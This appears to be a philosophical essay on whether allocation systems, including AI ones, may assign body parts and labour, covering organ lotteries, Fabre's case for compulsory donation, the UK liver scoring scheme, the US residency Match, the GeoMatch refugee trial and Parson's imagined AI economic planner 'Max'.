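The lottery is a good policy by most ordinary measures of need. The loser can still read and cross the road with one eye, and the winner, who had none, gains one. Nobody deserved their good eyes. Cohen reports that left-wing supporters of redistribution lose confidence when he asks them who should decide what happens to their eyes. He uses the case to win sympathy for self-ownership, not to prove it, and mentions other ways to resist the lottery, including Dworkin's line and the view that nobody has to help others until their own basic needs are met, with two eyes counted as a basic need. This last view would protect eyes better than kidneys, since people can live normally with one kidney.

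Cohen later argued that self-ownership did not explain the reaction. In his 1995 book, as discussed in Mises Wire's *The Power of Self-Ownership*, he imagines that everyone is born with empty sockets and that the state implants two eyes from a bank it owns. People would still object if the state took one back, even though it had always owned the eyes. Cohen concludes that they object to severe interference in someone's life. *The Power of Self-Ownership*, written from a libertarian position, replies that an act can be wrong for two reasons, so the loser of a lottery for natural eyes suffers both interference and theft. This is a fair defence of the consistency of self-ownership, but it means the lottery can no longer serve as evidence for self-ownership, because the interference alone would explain why people recoil.

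Freiman and Lerner infer from an experiment that disgust produces much of the intuition. Participants read about acts that violated self-ownership equally, but only some of the acts invaded the victim's body. In the invasive cases, 68 per cent thought the violation wrong, compared with 37 per cent in the others, and the invasive cases drew harsher judgments especially from people who were easily disgusted. Freiman and Lerner conclude that the intuition deserves less trust, since disgust also feeds prejudice against immigrants and fat people.

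The experiment weakens the inference from "don't take my eye" to "I own myself", because self-ownership can't explain why people react differently to acts that violate it equally. It does less to weaken Dworkin's line or Cohen's appeal to interference. Someone who thinks cutting a person open is a special kind of wrong would expect this difference, and would say that people notice the wrong through disgust.

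A court once decided a case similar to the eye lottery. Robert McFall was likely to die without a bone marrow transplant, and the only suitable donor, his cousin David Shimp, refused. McFall sued in Pennsylvania in 1978. According to Freiman and Lerner, the judge ruled against him, saying that compelling Shimp to donate "would change the very concept and principle upon which our society is founded". Marrow grows back, so Shimp would have lost much less than the loser of an eye lottery.

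### Harris's survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris goes further and defends killing the donor. Two patients are dying. Y needs a heart, Z needs lungs, and one healthy person, A, could supply both. Y and Z propose that everyone receive a number. When no organs were available from natural deaths and at least two patients could be saved, doctors would ask a central computer for a donor. The computer would pick a suitable number at random, and the person with that number would be killed.

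Harris argues that the lottery would make people safer, in reply to the objection that nobody would feel safe. Suppose that 50 people in a city of 100,000 die each year because they can't get an organ. If each donor saves two patients, 25 donors die instead of 50 patients, and a resident's yearly risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, says each donor would save four or five patients. If each saves five, ten donors die and the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. Singer says it would seem, at first glance, imprudent not to join.

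Harris's computer is an allocation system with some of the adjustable settings that real ones have. If the scheme produced a society dominated by the old, a programmer could have it aim for a better spread of ages. It would exclude patients who had ruined their own organs by smoking or drinking, although Harris admits that identifying them would be agonisingly hard. He also wonders whether anybody could be sure the lottery was safe from unscrupulous programmers.

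Y and Z have an answer to most objections. If someone objects that A is innocent, they reply that they are too. If someone objects that killing is worse than letting die, they reply that this assumes the point at issue, because a doctor who could save two people and chooses not to is also deciding who dies. Someone might also suggest holding the draw only among the dying, since Y's healthy lungs could save Z. Y and Z call this discrimination, because under the full lottery they would be no nearer death than anyone else. This last reply seems circular, because it is true only if it is already legitimate for the lottery to take A's organs, which is what they were supposed to show.

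J. G. Hanink objected that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intending A's death, whereas a doctor can fail to save them without intending theirs. Harris (1978) quotes this objection in a later reply, but the original article had already anticipated a similar one. Its answer was that Y and Z want a heart and lungs, not A's death, and would gladly accept artificial organs that worked as well. This answer is less effective against the right Otsuka defends, the right not to be intentionally used, because removing A's heart is intended even if A's death is an unwanted side effect.

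Harris thinks the most promising objection is that people are committed to a right of self-defence. Anyone who may kill A to save two others must accept that he may be killed on the same terms. Harris finds it odd that self-defence should count against a scheme that lengthens everyone's expected life. But a person can reasonably want something besides a long life, such as not being available for other people to use. The 1-in-10,000 figure measures Ana's chance of dying but leaves out that her organs are at the computer's disposal every day she is alive.

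Harris also describes a planet where everyone accepts the lottery and regards a man who runs when his number comes up as a murderer. He thinks visitors could respect the planet's morality. Walzer's test has trouble with this case, because people there see a healthy heart as belonging to whoever the computer names.

### Fabre: from taxes to kidneys

Cécile Fabre's proposal is harder to dismiss than the survival lottery, because it requires no killing and starts from a view many people hold. She argues that if the poor have a right to the money they need for a decent life, then the sick sometimes have a right to the body parts they need for a decent life. She considers material resources and body parts "relevantly analogous". As Eyal summarises her position, the state should take body parts from the healthy whenever this would give a sick person the prospect of a minimally flourishing life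 without denying it to anyone else.

That condition bars an allocator from taking hearts, and Fabre says that justice cannot require people to sacrifice their personhood without consent. Blood and bone marrow are well within what an allocator may take, since she thinks losing them is not much of a sacrifice. She isn't sure whether someone terrified of needles should be exempt. Her hunch is that someone who is healthy but very poor should give a pint of blood to save a life, but she hesitates to say that he has a duty to give a kidney. The kidney is the central case for ordinary healthy people. Eyal puts the risk of death from a properly performed removal at 3 in 10,000.

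In *Whose body is it anyway?* (2006), Fabre extends her argument to personal services as well as organs, and she also defends people's right to sell organs and sex under some circumstances. Her position reverses the usual arrangement, in which people may keep their kidneys but not sell them. Radin's test would let Ana give a kidney but not sell it, while Fabre would sometimes let her sell it and sometimes make her give it up.

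Mazor sets out the difficulty for anyone who wants to tax incomes but not take kidneys. In one case, Rich is an excellent farmer, and a fifth of his income would give Poor, who can't farm intensively, a minimally flourishing life. In the other, Healthy has two good kidneys, and one of them would do the same for Sick, who is on dialysis several times a week. Nozick and Fabre both think no principle distinguishes the two cases, so Nozick rejects the tax and Fabre accepts taking the kidney. Most people want to keep the tax but not take the kidney, so they need to find a difference that both philosophers have missed.

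Other people might have a claim on Rich's money because he earns it with the help of land, customers and public roads. Mazor replies that Healthy's body also depends on land and other people, since it constantly rebuilds itself from the food they provide. Losing a kidney hurts more than losing money, but Sick gains more from the kidney than Healthy loses, so weighing pain against benefit supports the transplant.

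Eyal answers that people usually see an intrusion into someone's body as utterly disrespectful, so the forced removal of a body part damages her opportunities for self-respect in a way that a tax bill doesn't. In her reply, *Against Body Exceptionalism*, Fabre takes this to be the central claim of his review. The claim fits how people feel, but it makes the body's protection depend on attitudes that could change. On Harris's planet, for example, people might be proud to give up a kidney.

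Mazor argues that each person has a sphere of authority that other people's needs do not automatically override, and that it includes both body and income. A person's right to something in this sphere is stronger the more closely that thing is connected to their identity. A kidney is more closely connected than a moderate slice of income, so Poor's need is enough to justify the tax, but Sick's is not enough to justify the operation. Because these rights have limits, doctors may still take the drop of blood that saves a billion people. These conclusions roughly match the common view. The argument is weakest on the kidney, since someone's career may have far more to do with who she is than an organ she has never seen.

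### Is the body a different kind of thing?

In *Against self-ownership* (2008), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues against what he calls the asymmetry thesis, the view that owning one's mind and body is intrinsically morally different from owning external things.

1. Rights over bodies have to rest on something deeper, such as people's autonomy or welfare.
2. How much an object contributes to someone's autonomy or welfare depends on facts about the world.
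3. If the facts were different, some body parts would matter less and some external things would matter more.
4. So the difference between bodies and other resources is one of degree, and depends on circumstances.

If people's arms dropped off painlessly each spring and grew back within a week, they would have little reason to want a veto over how the shed arms were used. A patient with kidney failure may already need her dialysis machine more than she needs control over some parts of her body. An allocator that accepted this argument would consider how much each object matters to each person, and would have no reason to treat body parts differently from other objects.

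Defenders of the asymmetry can reject the first step by arguing that what people owe one another is respect, that respect rules out using someone merely as a means, and that a human person is a living organism, not a mind that uses one. On this view, cutting out Ana's eye is doing something to Ana herself, whereas towing her car is doing something only to the car. The way people act gives some support to the idea that a hand is part of a person rather than a tool. Ana turns a screwdriver by turning her hand, but she doesn't turn her hand by doing something else first.

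The reply also resolves Cohen's case of state-supplied eyes. Once the eyes are connected to the recipient's nerves and she sees with them, they are part of her, and it no longer matters who paid for them. An artificial limb wired into the nervous system would also count as part of the person, though a detachable one might not.

Lippert-Rasmussen denies that a person is a whole body. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, many people would say that Ana had gone with it, which suggests that the rest of her old body was something she had rather than part of her. A defender of the whole-body view can answer that what makes Ana the same person next year is a separate question from what she is made up of now. Her whole body might be part of her today even if she could survive losing everything but her brain.

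That answer seems good enough to preserve the asymmetry. It shows that taking a body part wrongs a person in a way that taking money does not, but it can't show how serious the wrong is, because a drop of blood is as much a part of the survivor as his eye is. So it gives an allocator a reason to keep bodies out of the pool, but another standard, perhaps Mazor's scale of closeness to identity, is needed to judge when an emergency is grave enough for an exception.

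### How Britain ranks patients for livers

Allocation systems have handled human organs for many years. One example is the United Kingdom's scheme for livers, which NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it, introduced in March 2018. Before then, most livers from deceased donors went to patients in the same region. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, staff now match them nationally to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme's ranking of patients applies to livers from donors declared dead by the brain-death criterion and to adults who are not in the most urgent category.

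Doctors first decide who may join the liver transplant waiting list, under a selection policy that NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) last updated in November 2025. When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient, and staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's surgeons can turn it down.

According to agediscrimination.info, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, including age and severity of illness, and seven about the donor. The reference patient in a technical paper from NHS Blood and Transplant gives an idea of the patient facts. He is a 51-year-old outpatient with alcohol-related liver disease who is not receiving treatment to replace his kidney function. The paper also lists his blood levels of bilirubin, creatinine and sodium, and a measure of how fast his blood clots. For a patient with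 liver cancer, the inputs also include the number and size of the tumours.

From these facts the software predicts two survival curves. Let $S_1(t)$ be the patient's chance of being alive $t$ years from now if she receives this liver, and $S_0(t)$ her chance if she stays on the list. The score is in essence

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 \big(S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big)\,dt,$$

which is the extra time she can expect to live over the next five years because of the transplant. This is the greatest-gain rule that Das found in battlefield medicine, with a limit on how far ahead anyone looks.

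The limit matters a great deal for young patients. The figures below are invented to show why.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, without the liver | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Gain over five years | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Expected years alive in total, without the liver | 1.5 | 6 |
| Expected years alive in total, with the liver | 12 | 35 |
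| Gain over a lifetime | 10.5 | 29 |

The older patient ranks ahead of the younger one on the five-year count but behind on the lifetime count. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their five-year gain, and the five-year count leaves out the decades they could gain afterwards.

Critics have focused on younger patients. The agediscrimination.info article says that younger patients had always waited longer for a liver and that the gap kept widening under the algorithm. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the score redirected livers from younger to older patients, that death rates became equal across the age range, and that fewer people died in the short term while waiting. An earlier evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the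 United Kingdom*, also found that deaths on the list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplant.

The change that disadvantaged younger patients also helped even out the death rates. The scheme did well if fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait. But if fairness means giving everyone a chance at a full life, a 28-year-old who waits for years behind people in their sixties has a strong complaint. Longer predictions would be less reliable, which is a good reason for caution about counting benefit over a lifetime, but five years is still not a neutral choice. Walzer's test doesn't settle which idea of fairness is right, because both treat a liver as a medical good for people who need it.

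The scheme's basic design has changed little. During the first months of the Covid pandemic, from late March to July 2020, transplant centres could consider an offered liver for any of their patients, not only the one selected by the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022 and was still monitoring the scheme after 90 months. Updating the estimates can correct outdated predictions, but it does not by itself change the five-year window.

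The software runs only after the donor has died and the question of consent has been dealt with separately, so its ranking does not decide whose liver is available. All four nations of the United Kingdom now presume that most adults agree to donate after death unless they have opted out, so "given" may not be the right word for the liver of somebody who never thought about it. Anyone can refuse in advance by joining a register, and the law does not presume that anyone agrees to donate while alive. The seven facts about the donor describe a liver that is already on offer, and the system holds no list of healthy people ranked by how useful their livers would be.

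Fabre notes that a liver recovers its function within four to six weeks after surgeons remove a lobe. Someone persuaded by her argument could easily add a list of healthy adults as possible sources and use the software to find the best pairings. The score would need adjusting for lobes from living donors, but extra years of life would count in the same way, and the total would probably rise. The present scheme leaves healthy people out because lawmakers and hospitals decide who counts as a donor before the calculation begins.

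## May people be assigned to work they have not chosen?

Hospitals can get livers from people who have died, but if sick people have a right to care, living people have to provide it. The same goes for teaching children and growing food. In the encyclopedia entry *Productive Justice*, Berkey (2026) observes that egalitarian philosophers of the late twentieth century mostly asked how to divide resources and paid little attention to the fact that people had to produce them first. Libertarians did notice this, and Nozick used the connection to compare taxes on earnings with forced labour.

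Labour is a harder case than the body. People need each other's labour every day, and most adults already spend much of the week working for others without feeling violated. But a kidney operation takes a few hours, while a career can last forty years and shape most of a person's life.

Most theories of justice accept some claim on people's work. The best-known version is Karl Marx's "from each according to their ability, to each according to their needs". Berkey thinks nobody can plausibly owe the most productive work they are capable of for as many hours as they can stand, so he takes the slogan to require a fair share of hours or burdens. An AI allocation system would apply that limit only if someone wrote it into the objective function. Warehouse software that maximised only the number of pallets moved would schedule a worker for every hour in which she could still move one. The claim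 on labour would also shrink if machines did most of the work, though Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2024), in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, hold that people should share care work equally even then.

### The doctor who would rather garden

In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen imagines a woman who could work as a doctor or as a gardener. Lang (2016) calls her Sarah in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*. Her first choice is to be a doctor for £50,000 a year, her second is to be a gardener for £20,000, and her last is to be a doctor for £20,000. The egalitarian salary in her society is £20,000. At that salary, she would still enjoy being a doctor more than most people enjoy their work, but she would prefer gardening.

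Cohen uses the case to test three values: equality, occupational freedom, and efficiency in the economist's sense, which means that no available change would make somebody better off without making anyone else worse off.

| | Equality | Efficiency | Occupational freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor at £50,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gardener at £20,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctor at £20,000 | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

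Suppose, using an invented figure, that Sarah's work as a doctor is worth £60,000 a year more to other people than her gardening. They could pay her the extra £30,000 and still be £30,000 better off, and she would be happier too, so leaving her as a gardener wastes a chance to benefit everyone. Having her work as a doctor for £20,000 is efficient, because any change that pleased her would leave her patients or whoever pays her worse off. But it is the option she likes least, so it seems that somebody would have to make her take it. An allocator told to pursue only equality and efficiency would make Sarah work as a doctor at ordinary pay.

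### Paying her or appealing to her conscience

The political philosopher John Rawls would pay Sarah the £50,000. He allows inequalities that improve the position of the worst off, and Sarah's patients are better off with a well-paid doctor than with none. He also ranks basic liberties above the distribution of income. His usual lists of those liberties leave out choosing one's occupation, but Lang thinks a charitable reading of Rawls includes it, because choosing one's work is an important way of making something of one's life. On this view, an allocation system may offer Sarah money to work as a doctor but may not assign her to the job.

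Cohen objects that the extra £30,000 is necessary only because Sarah is unwilling to do the work without it. If she agrees with Rawls that talents are a matter of luck, it is hard to see how she can justify holding out for more than twice what everyone else gets, when she could treat the same patients for £20,000. Cohen accepts that paying her may be the best thing to do, all things considered, but he denies that the result is just.

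He answers that Sarah ought to become a doctor for £20,000, but that the state ought not to force her. If she does it because she thinks it is right, she does it freely, and the society gets all three values at once. He points out that people who refrain from murder out of conscience have not lost any freedom worth worrying about. Lang replies that someone could defend a rule against sex before marriage in the same way. How much a supposed duty restricts people's lives is part of the evidence about whether they have that duty.

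A more serious difficulty is explaining why Cohen stops at persuasion. He supports taxing people by force for the sake of the badly off. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that his case against coerced labour fails, particularly in light of that support. Cohen gives four reasons against coercion:

- People would hide their talents to avoid conscription.
- Planners would know too little to assign jobs well.
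- Fear of punishment would crowd out people's sense of justice.
- An authority that assigned jobs would have to use intimate knowledge of what pleases and bores each person, which he describes as an invasion of the "inner economy".

The third reason is weak, because someone can obey a law out of conviction even though she would be punished for breaking it, as most people do with the law against murder. The first two depend on planners' ignorance. A system that could infer Sarah's aptitude from her school and work records would largely remove them and make the fourth more pressing. Lang doubts that the fourth adds much, since Cohen already lets people pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent rather than live as engines for others' welfare. That seems hasty, because a limit on how much a system may take from Sarah doesn't limit what it may find out about her in order to take it.

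Cohen also says he would see nothing wrong with a truly just state legislating who does which job, without coercion, if it had the information. Lang asks what would then be wrong with enforcing that law against someone who stopped complying. Cohen's position is least secure here, and he admitted that he was not satisfied with his own thinking.

### Wages that nobody keeps

Joseph Carens, in *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981), separates two functions of a wage: showing people where others want their work, and rewarding them for doing it. In his scheme the hospital still offers Sarah £50,000 and the gardening firm still offers £20,000, but taxes then leave everyone with the same income, so the offers serve only as information. Sarah takes the hospital job because she believes she should contribute where her work is worth most, and no planner needs to know what she is good at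 or what bores her. Equal incomes also remove a common complaint about prices, that they reflect the wishes of the rich more than those of the poor.

With equal incomes, however, Sarah prefers gardening. Even if the hospital raised its offer to £80,000, she would have no selfish reason to accept, only a moral one. Carens openly relies on moral motives, so this is a doubt about whether the scheme would work rather than a flaw in its logic. Markus Furendal raised a deeper objection in 2019, which applies even if everyone is conscientious. As Berkey reports it, people with a duty to earn the highest market price cannot fulfil it through valuable work that has no market price, such as unpaid care. A man who spends his days looking after his disabled father would count as contributing nothing. The state could pay him, but it would then have to decide what his care was worth, and the scheme was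 meant to spare it such decisions.

### When no doctor will go

Lucas Stanczyk raises the problem without assuming that incomes should be equal. In a 2012 article, also called *Productive Justice*, he considers places where people can't get basic medical care because too few doctors will work there. Many people hold three beliefs that conflict in such a case. They believe that nobody acts unjustly by taking any legal job they like, that the state may not force people into jobs except to protect basic liberties, as with military conscription, and that justice entitles everyone to basic medical care. But if no doctor has a duty to go and the state may not send one, then nobody has failed in a duty of justice, so it is hard to call the lack of care an injustice.

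Stanczyk argues that states can't always rely on higher pay to fill shortages of doctors, because poor countries can't match the salaries that richer countries offer, and a rich country may have more urgent uses for the money. He proposes that states may sometimes require newly trained doctors to spend some time in underserved areas in exchange for free training, or may temporarily stop them from emigrating. He doesn't think compulsory service violates occupational freedom, since anyone who wants to avoid it can choose another profession.

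Berkey uses that last point against him. Suppose a country trains the 1,000 doctors a year it needs, but they all settle in the rich cities. The government introduces two years of compulsory service, which puts some students off medicine, and the country now trains only 800. Berkey concludes that the policy can't guarantee care for everyone unless the state also conscripts people into medical school.

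The example weakens Stanczyk's argument less than it appears to. If 800 new doctors a year each served two years, up to 1,600 would be working at any time in underserved regions that previously had hardly any. The shortage might remain, but it could be much smaller, and Stanczyk could reasonably accept that.

Berkey's other objection is stronger. Stanczyk seems to accept that doctors do nothing unjust by staying in the city, yet he would let the state compel them to leave. It would be strange if the state could force people to make a sacrifice they had no duty to make voluntarily. Stanczyk, who requires burdens to be distributed fairly, might reply that the duty begins only when a scheme does this, much as people can owe a tax without having had a duty to donate the same sum. But he would then have to give up the claim that choices of occupation are never unjust, because a doctor who dodged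 a fair scheme would be doing wrong.

### How the residency match works

A central system called the Match already assigns American medical graduates to jobs in hospital training programmes, known as residencies. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private non-profit organisation, runs the Match. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes the procedure.

1. Applicants rank the programmes they want, and programmes rank the applicants they want.
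2. The software tries to place each applicant in the first programme on her list.
3. If that programme has ranked her and has a free post, she gets it provisionally. If its posts are full, she displaces a provisional holder whom the programme ranks below her. Otherwise the software tries the next programme on her list.
4. A displaced applicant moves on to the next programme on his own list.
5. When nobody has any moves left, the provisional matches become final.

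Suppose three hospitals have one post each. City prefers Evan, then Farah, then Dina. Lake prefers Dina, then Farah, then Evan. Hill will take anyone.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | City | Lake | Hill |
| Evan | City | Lake | |
| Farah | Lake | City | Hill |

Dina provisionally gets City, then Evan displaces her and she gets Lake. Farah is turned down by Lake, which prefers Dina, and by City, which prefers Evan, so she ends up at Hill. If Farah had left Hill off her list, she would have had no post and Hill would have had no doctor. Hill's need could not have overridden her omission, which works like the hard constraint on Ana's nights.

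Farah also has no reason to lie about her preferences, at least in this simple version without couples who apply together. Ranking City first would not have got her a place there. Ana, by contrast, could gain by exaggerating how much she disliked nights.

Applicants mostly lose the power to refuse once they have submitted their lists. Under the applicant agreement from NRMP (2023), neither the applicant nor the programme can release the other from a match without an NRMP waiver or deferral. Seniors at American medical schools cannot withdraw themselves, according to NRMP's *The Match Terms and Topics*. An applicant can refuse any particular hospital by leaving it off her list, but if she refuses them all, she may go a year without a residency.

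In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted rankings and 38,354 of them, about 80 per cent, matched to a first-year post (NRMP, 2026). The rate was 93.5 per cent for MD seniors at American schools and 56.4 per cent for graduates of foreign schools who were not American citizens. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2026) reports that the share of graduating students who got their first choice fell slowly over a long period but has been stable for the past five years.

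Programmes still had 2,862 empty posts after the software ran, including 899 in family medicine. This resembles the gap that worries Stanczyk. A lack of applicants can't explain all the empty posts, because more than 9,000 people who had submitted rankings got no first-year post. Hospitals can also refuse applicants by leaving them off their lists. Unmatched applicants can apply for the remaining posts in a follow-up round, but nobody has to take one.

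### Sending refugees where they are likely to find work

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration has tested an early version of GeoMatch, a tool that recommends one of the country's 26 cantons for each refugee or family. It starts from predictions instead of the refugees' wishes. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed GeoMatch, describe this version in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

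1. An officer enters a case that has no legal tie to a particular canton.
2. For each canton, a separate statistical model predicts what share of the next three years each adult would spend in work. It uses the person's gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language.
3. The software averages the predictions for the adults in the case.
4. It looks for placements that raise total predicted employment, within quotas for each canton and for groups of nationalities. Because cases arrive one at a time, it simulates later arrivals and picks a canton that leaves suitable places for them.
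5. The officer accepts the recommendation or overrides it.

The refugees can refuse very little. The ordinary Swiss procedure ignores their preferences too, apart from narrow exceptions such as close family ties and health needs, so GeoMatch did not take away a choice they had before. The law also restricts moves between cantons. In the comparison group, only 5.4 per cent of cases had a member living outside the assigned canton at any time in the first three years. Refugees could still look for any job they liked once they arrived, but the Secretariat chose an objective that counts a month of work in a hotel kitchen the same as a month of engineering.

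Officers had the final say, but this was a weak safeguard, and in practice GeoMatch was an allocation system. Officers did not know whether a recommendation came from GeoMatch or from a random draw that imitated the usual procedure, and they followed about 97 per cent of both kinds. They were probably not checking either kind very closely.

The trial covered about 2,000 cases from January 2020 to June 2023. In the comparison group, adults spent 22.3 per cent of their first three years in work. GeoMatch recommendations raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33, so the true effect could be close to zero. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points, but the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance. The effect grew with time. After three years, 47.7 per cent of comparison cases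 had an adult in work, and the recommendations raised this share by 5.2 points. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the gain came from better matching rather than from sending more people to places with more jobs.

Earlier studies had reported larger improvements. They used historical records to estimate what would have happened if the software had chosen the placements. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains how this method can produce false gains. Suppose a woman has a 20 per cent chance of finding work in every canton, but errors in the model produce predictions between 15 and 27 per cent. The software sends her to the canton with the highest prediction, and a study that scores the placement with the same predictions reports a gain of seven percentage points, although her chance of finding work has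 not changed. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data in which no placement policy could beat a random one, and the standard method still reported gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent found in published estimates.

In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues re-estimated the American gains with other methods in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). Their results were similar in size, and most were statistically significant. The Swiss trial is better evidence because it measured outcomes for people the Secretariat had actually placed. The original Swiss study predicted that employment would rise by 11 points, and the closest figure from the trial is 4.6. The trial's tighter quotas and more limited information about each refugee explain some of that gap, so the original prediction may be less exaggerated than the gap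 suggests.

Refugee matching can take account of what refugees want. Re:Match's *Transition to Stability* (2025) describes a pilot that used Ukrainians' preferences, along with other data, to move 78 of them from Poland to six German municipalities. A second phase brought the total to 137, according to Governance Platform's *Re:Match in its second year*. These numbers are too small to compare with the Swiss results, but the Swiss results give a rough idea of how much work refugees might lose if they chose for themselves. GeoMatch's gain over a random draw was about 0.7 months of work per adult over three years. If Swiss refugees could pick among the open places and their choices did no better than chance, they would lose about that much work on average. They might well do better, since they know their own education, work experience and language skills, none of which the Swiss register records.

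## Could an AI plan an economy without directing the people in it?

GeoMatch sends a refugee to a canton and leaves her to find her own job there. An AI that ran a whole economy would have to make sure that hospitals had nurses, bakeries had flour and somebody drove the lorries. Critics of central planning have long objected that planners can't do the job well, and that a state can't control production without taking away liberties its citizens are entitled to keep. Parson (2020), in *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy, notes that only the objection about competence depends on the state of technology, so better computers might answer it without addressing the one about liberty.

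### The socialist calculation debate

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners could not compare ways of making things. Suppose a planner has to choose between a steel bridge and a concrete one. She can count the tonnes of each material, but she can't learn from the count what other builders would have done with them. In a market, those builders bid for the steel, and its price reflects how much they want it. Mises thought steel and other means of production could not have genuine prices unless they were privately owned.

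Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if unsold steel piled up. Lange left consumer goods and labour to ordinary markets, so his board would not have assigned anyone to a job. But it would have told factory managers to minimise their average costs and then taxed away the whole surplus, leaving them little reason to run their factories well.

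In 1945, Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. A shopkeeper may know that a lorry is coming back half empty, or that a customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Hayek argued that a planner could never gather millions of such facts in time to use them. In his last answer, published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy. Neither claim could be tested at the time, because both depended on what future machines could do.

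### Three designs for Max

Parson, a law professor, gives Max unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. He assumes that goods are still scarce, firms still exist and people still work, though perhaps far fewer of them than today. Max does not tell anyone what to eat, what to wear or where to go on holiday. Parson gives three reasons: he dislikes being told what to consume, he thinks such choices are too close to basic liberties, and Max has to observe free choices to learn what people want. The third reason would weaken if software learned to predict choices without observing them, but the appeal to liberty would not.

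He then compares three designs.

| Design | What Max sets | What firms decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity Max | Each firm's inputs and output quota | How to meet the quota | Managers can meet the quota and still cheat |
| Price Max | Every price, including wages | What to make, how to make it and whom to hire | Max has to work out prices that markets would have revealed |
| Pigovian Max | A tax or subsidy on top of each market price | The same, plus the starting price | Market prices may be misleading |

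Under Quantity Max, a bakery receives flour, workers and an order for 10,000 loaves. The manager can fill the order with bad bread, sell some of the flour on the side or bully the staff. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from the manager's interests and what she can hide. Max could give her more detailed orders, but there would be little point in having a human manager if it took away all her discretion. Parson also rejects this design on grounds of liberty, since it compels production and exchange and might compel labour too.

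Price Max lets the bakery keep some of its profit, so the manager has a reason to look for cheaper flour and bake bread that people like. Max sets wages and may run a clearinghouse that suggests jobs, but nobody has to take one. Parson thinks work, like consumption, is too closely linked to liberty for Max to assign it. Max must work out every price from data on resources, technology and tastes, which is difficult. If it succeeds, most of its prices will be close to those that buyers and sellers would have reached by themselves.

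This leads Parson to the third design, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who analysed taxes on activities that harm other people. Suppose a bakery and a café agree on £2 for a loaf, and the fumes from baking it do 30p of damage to the neighbours. Max would add a 30p tax. Max would also subsidise goods that benefit outsiders, such as health care and education, and take away the extra profit that firms make when they face little competition.

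Parson prefers Pigovian Max because it uses the information in market prices and leaves people free to make their own bargains. It also corrects for the harms those bargains do to others. Pigovian Max resembles the sales taxes that liberal states already impose, though its rates would vary far more between transactions. Parson accepts that some of these taxes could drive firms out of business, and that their owners might claim the state had taken their property without compensation.

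The design needs more data than it first appears to. Buyers and sellers who expect Max to adjust their price may bargain less carefully, or rig the starting price to get a better adjustment. Max would then have to check some prices by estimating them itself, as Price Max does. Parson mentions this possibility but assumes the market prices remain good enough to use.

### What remains of a worker's choice

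Parson provisionally keeps Pigovian Max out of negotiations over wages and working conditions. If a firm makes something harmful, Max taxes the product or its inputs and doesn't need to change the pay of the people who make it. As in Carens's tax scheme, people can still see from wages where employers want their work, but Parson leaves open how equal their final incomes should be.

Firms in this economy still sometimes tell employees to do things they would rather not do, and sometimes dismiss them. Parson doesn't believe that large-scale production can be fully voluntary for each worker or fully democratic for all of them together. But he thinks wages can no longer be the main way of distributing income when much less work is available, so he assumes some acceptable arrangement for people without jobs. People can then refuse a job without facing an intolerable alternative, so employers have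 to make jobs attractive enough to choose.

The assumed income seems to protect workers more than Max does. If Ana could live decently without signing, the employer who offered her a ten-year contract when her savings ran out would have to offer better terms, whether or not a computer was taxing bread. Without the income, Pigovian Max would leave her as exposed as before, because it does not intervene in the employment contract. So Parson's reason for thinking that people would be free to refuse work depends largely on a policy outside Max, and he says he will not work out its details.

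### When prices act like orders

Max becomes more intrusive if it sets a separate price for each person. Parson notes that it could estimate the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay, then divide the difference as its objective function required. Suppose a version of Max set wages, and it calculated that a nurse would work a night shift for as little as £90 and that the hospital would pay up to £200. At any wage between those figures, the nurse would agree and the patients would get their care. Max could pay her £190 to reduce inequality. It could also pay her £91, charge the hospital £199 and send £108 to the treasury.

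The second arrangement is a very efficient tax, since the shift still takes place. But Max can collect it only by finding out how badly the nurse needs money and how much she minds working nights, which is close to what Cohen called an invasion of the "inner economy". The arrangement also takes nearly all the benefit of the bargain from her, while leaving her formally free to decline.

Parson considers a more attractive use of the same power, an "unhappy worker tax" on firms that make their employees miserable, which would give managers a reason to stop bullying people. But a system that can levy this tax can also levy others, and Parson imagines a planner taxing people for private vices, grumpiness, strange looks or unpopular religious beliefs. He warns that Max could exercise "individualized tyranny" by pricing people's labour and setting the terms of everything they can buy.

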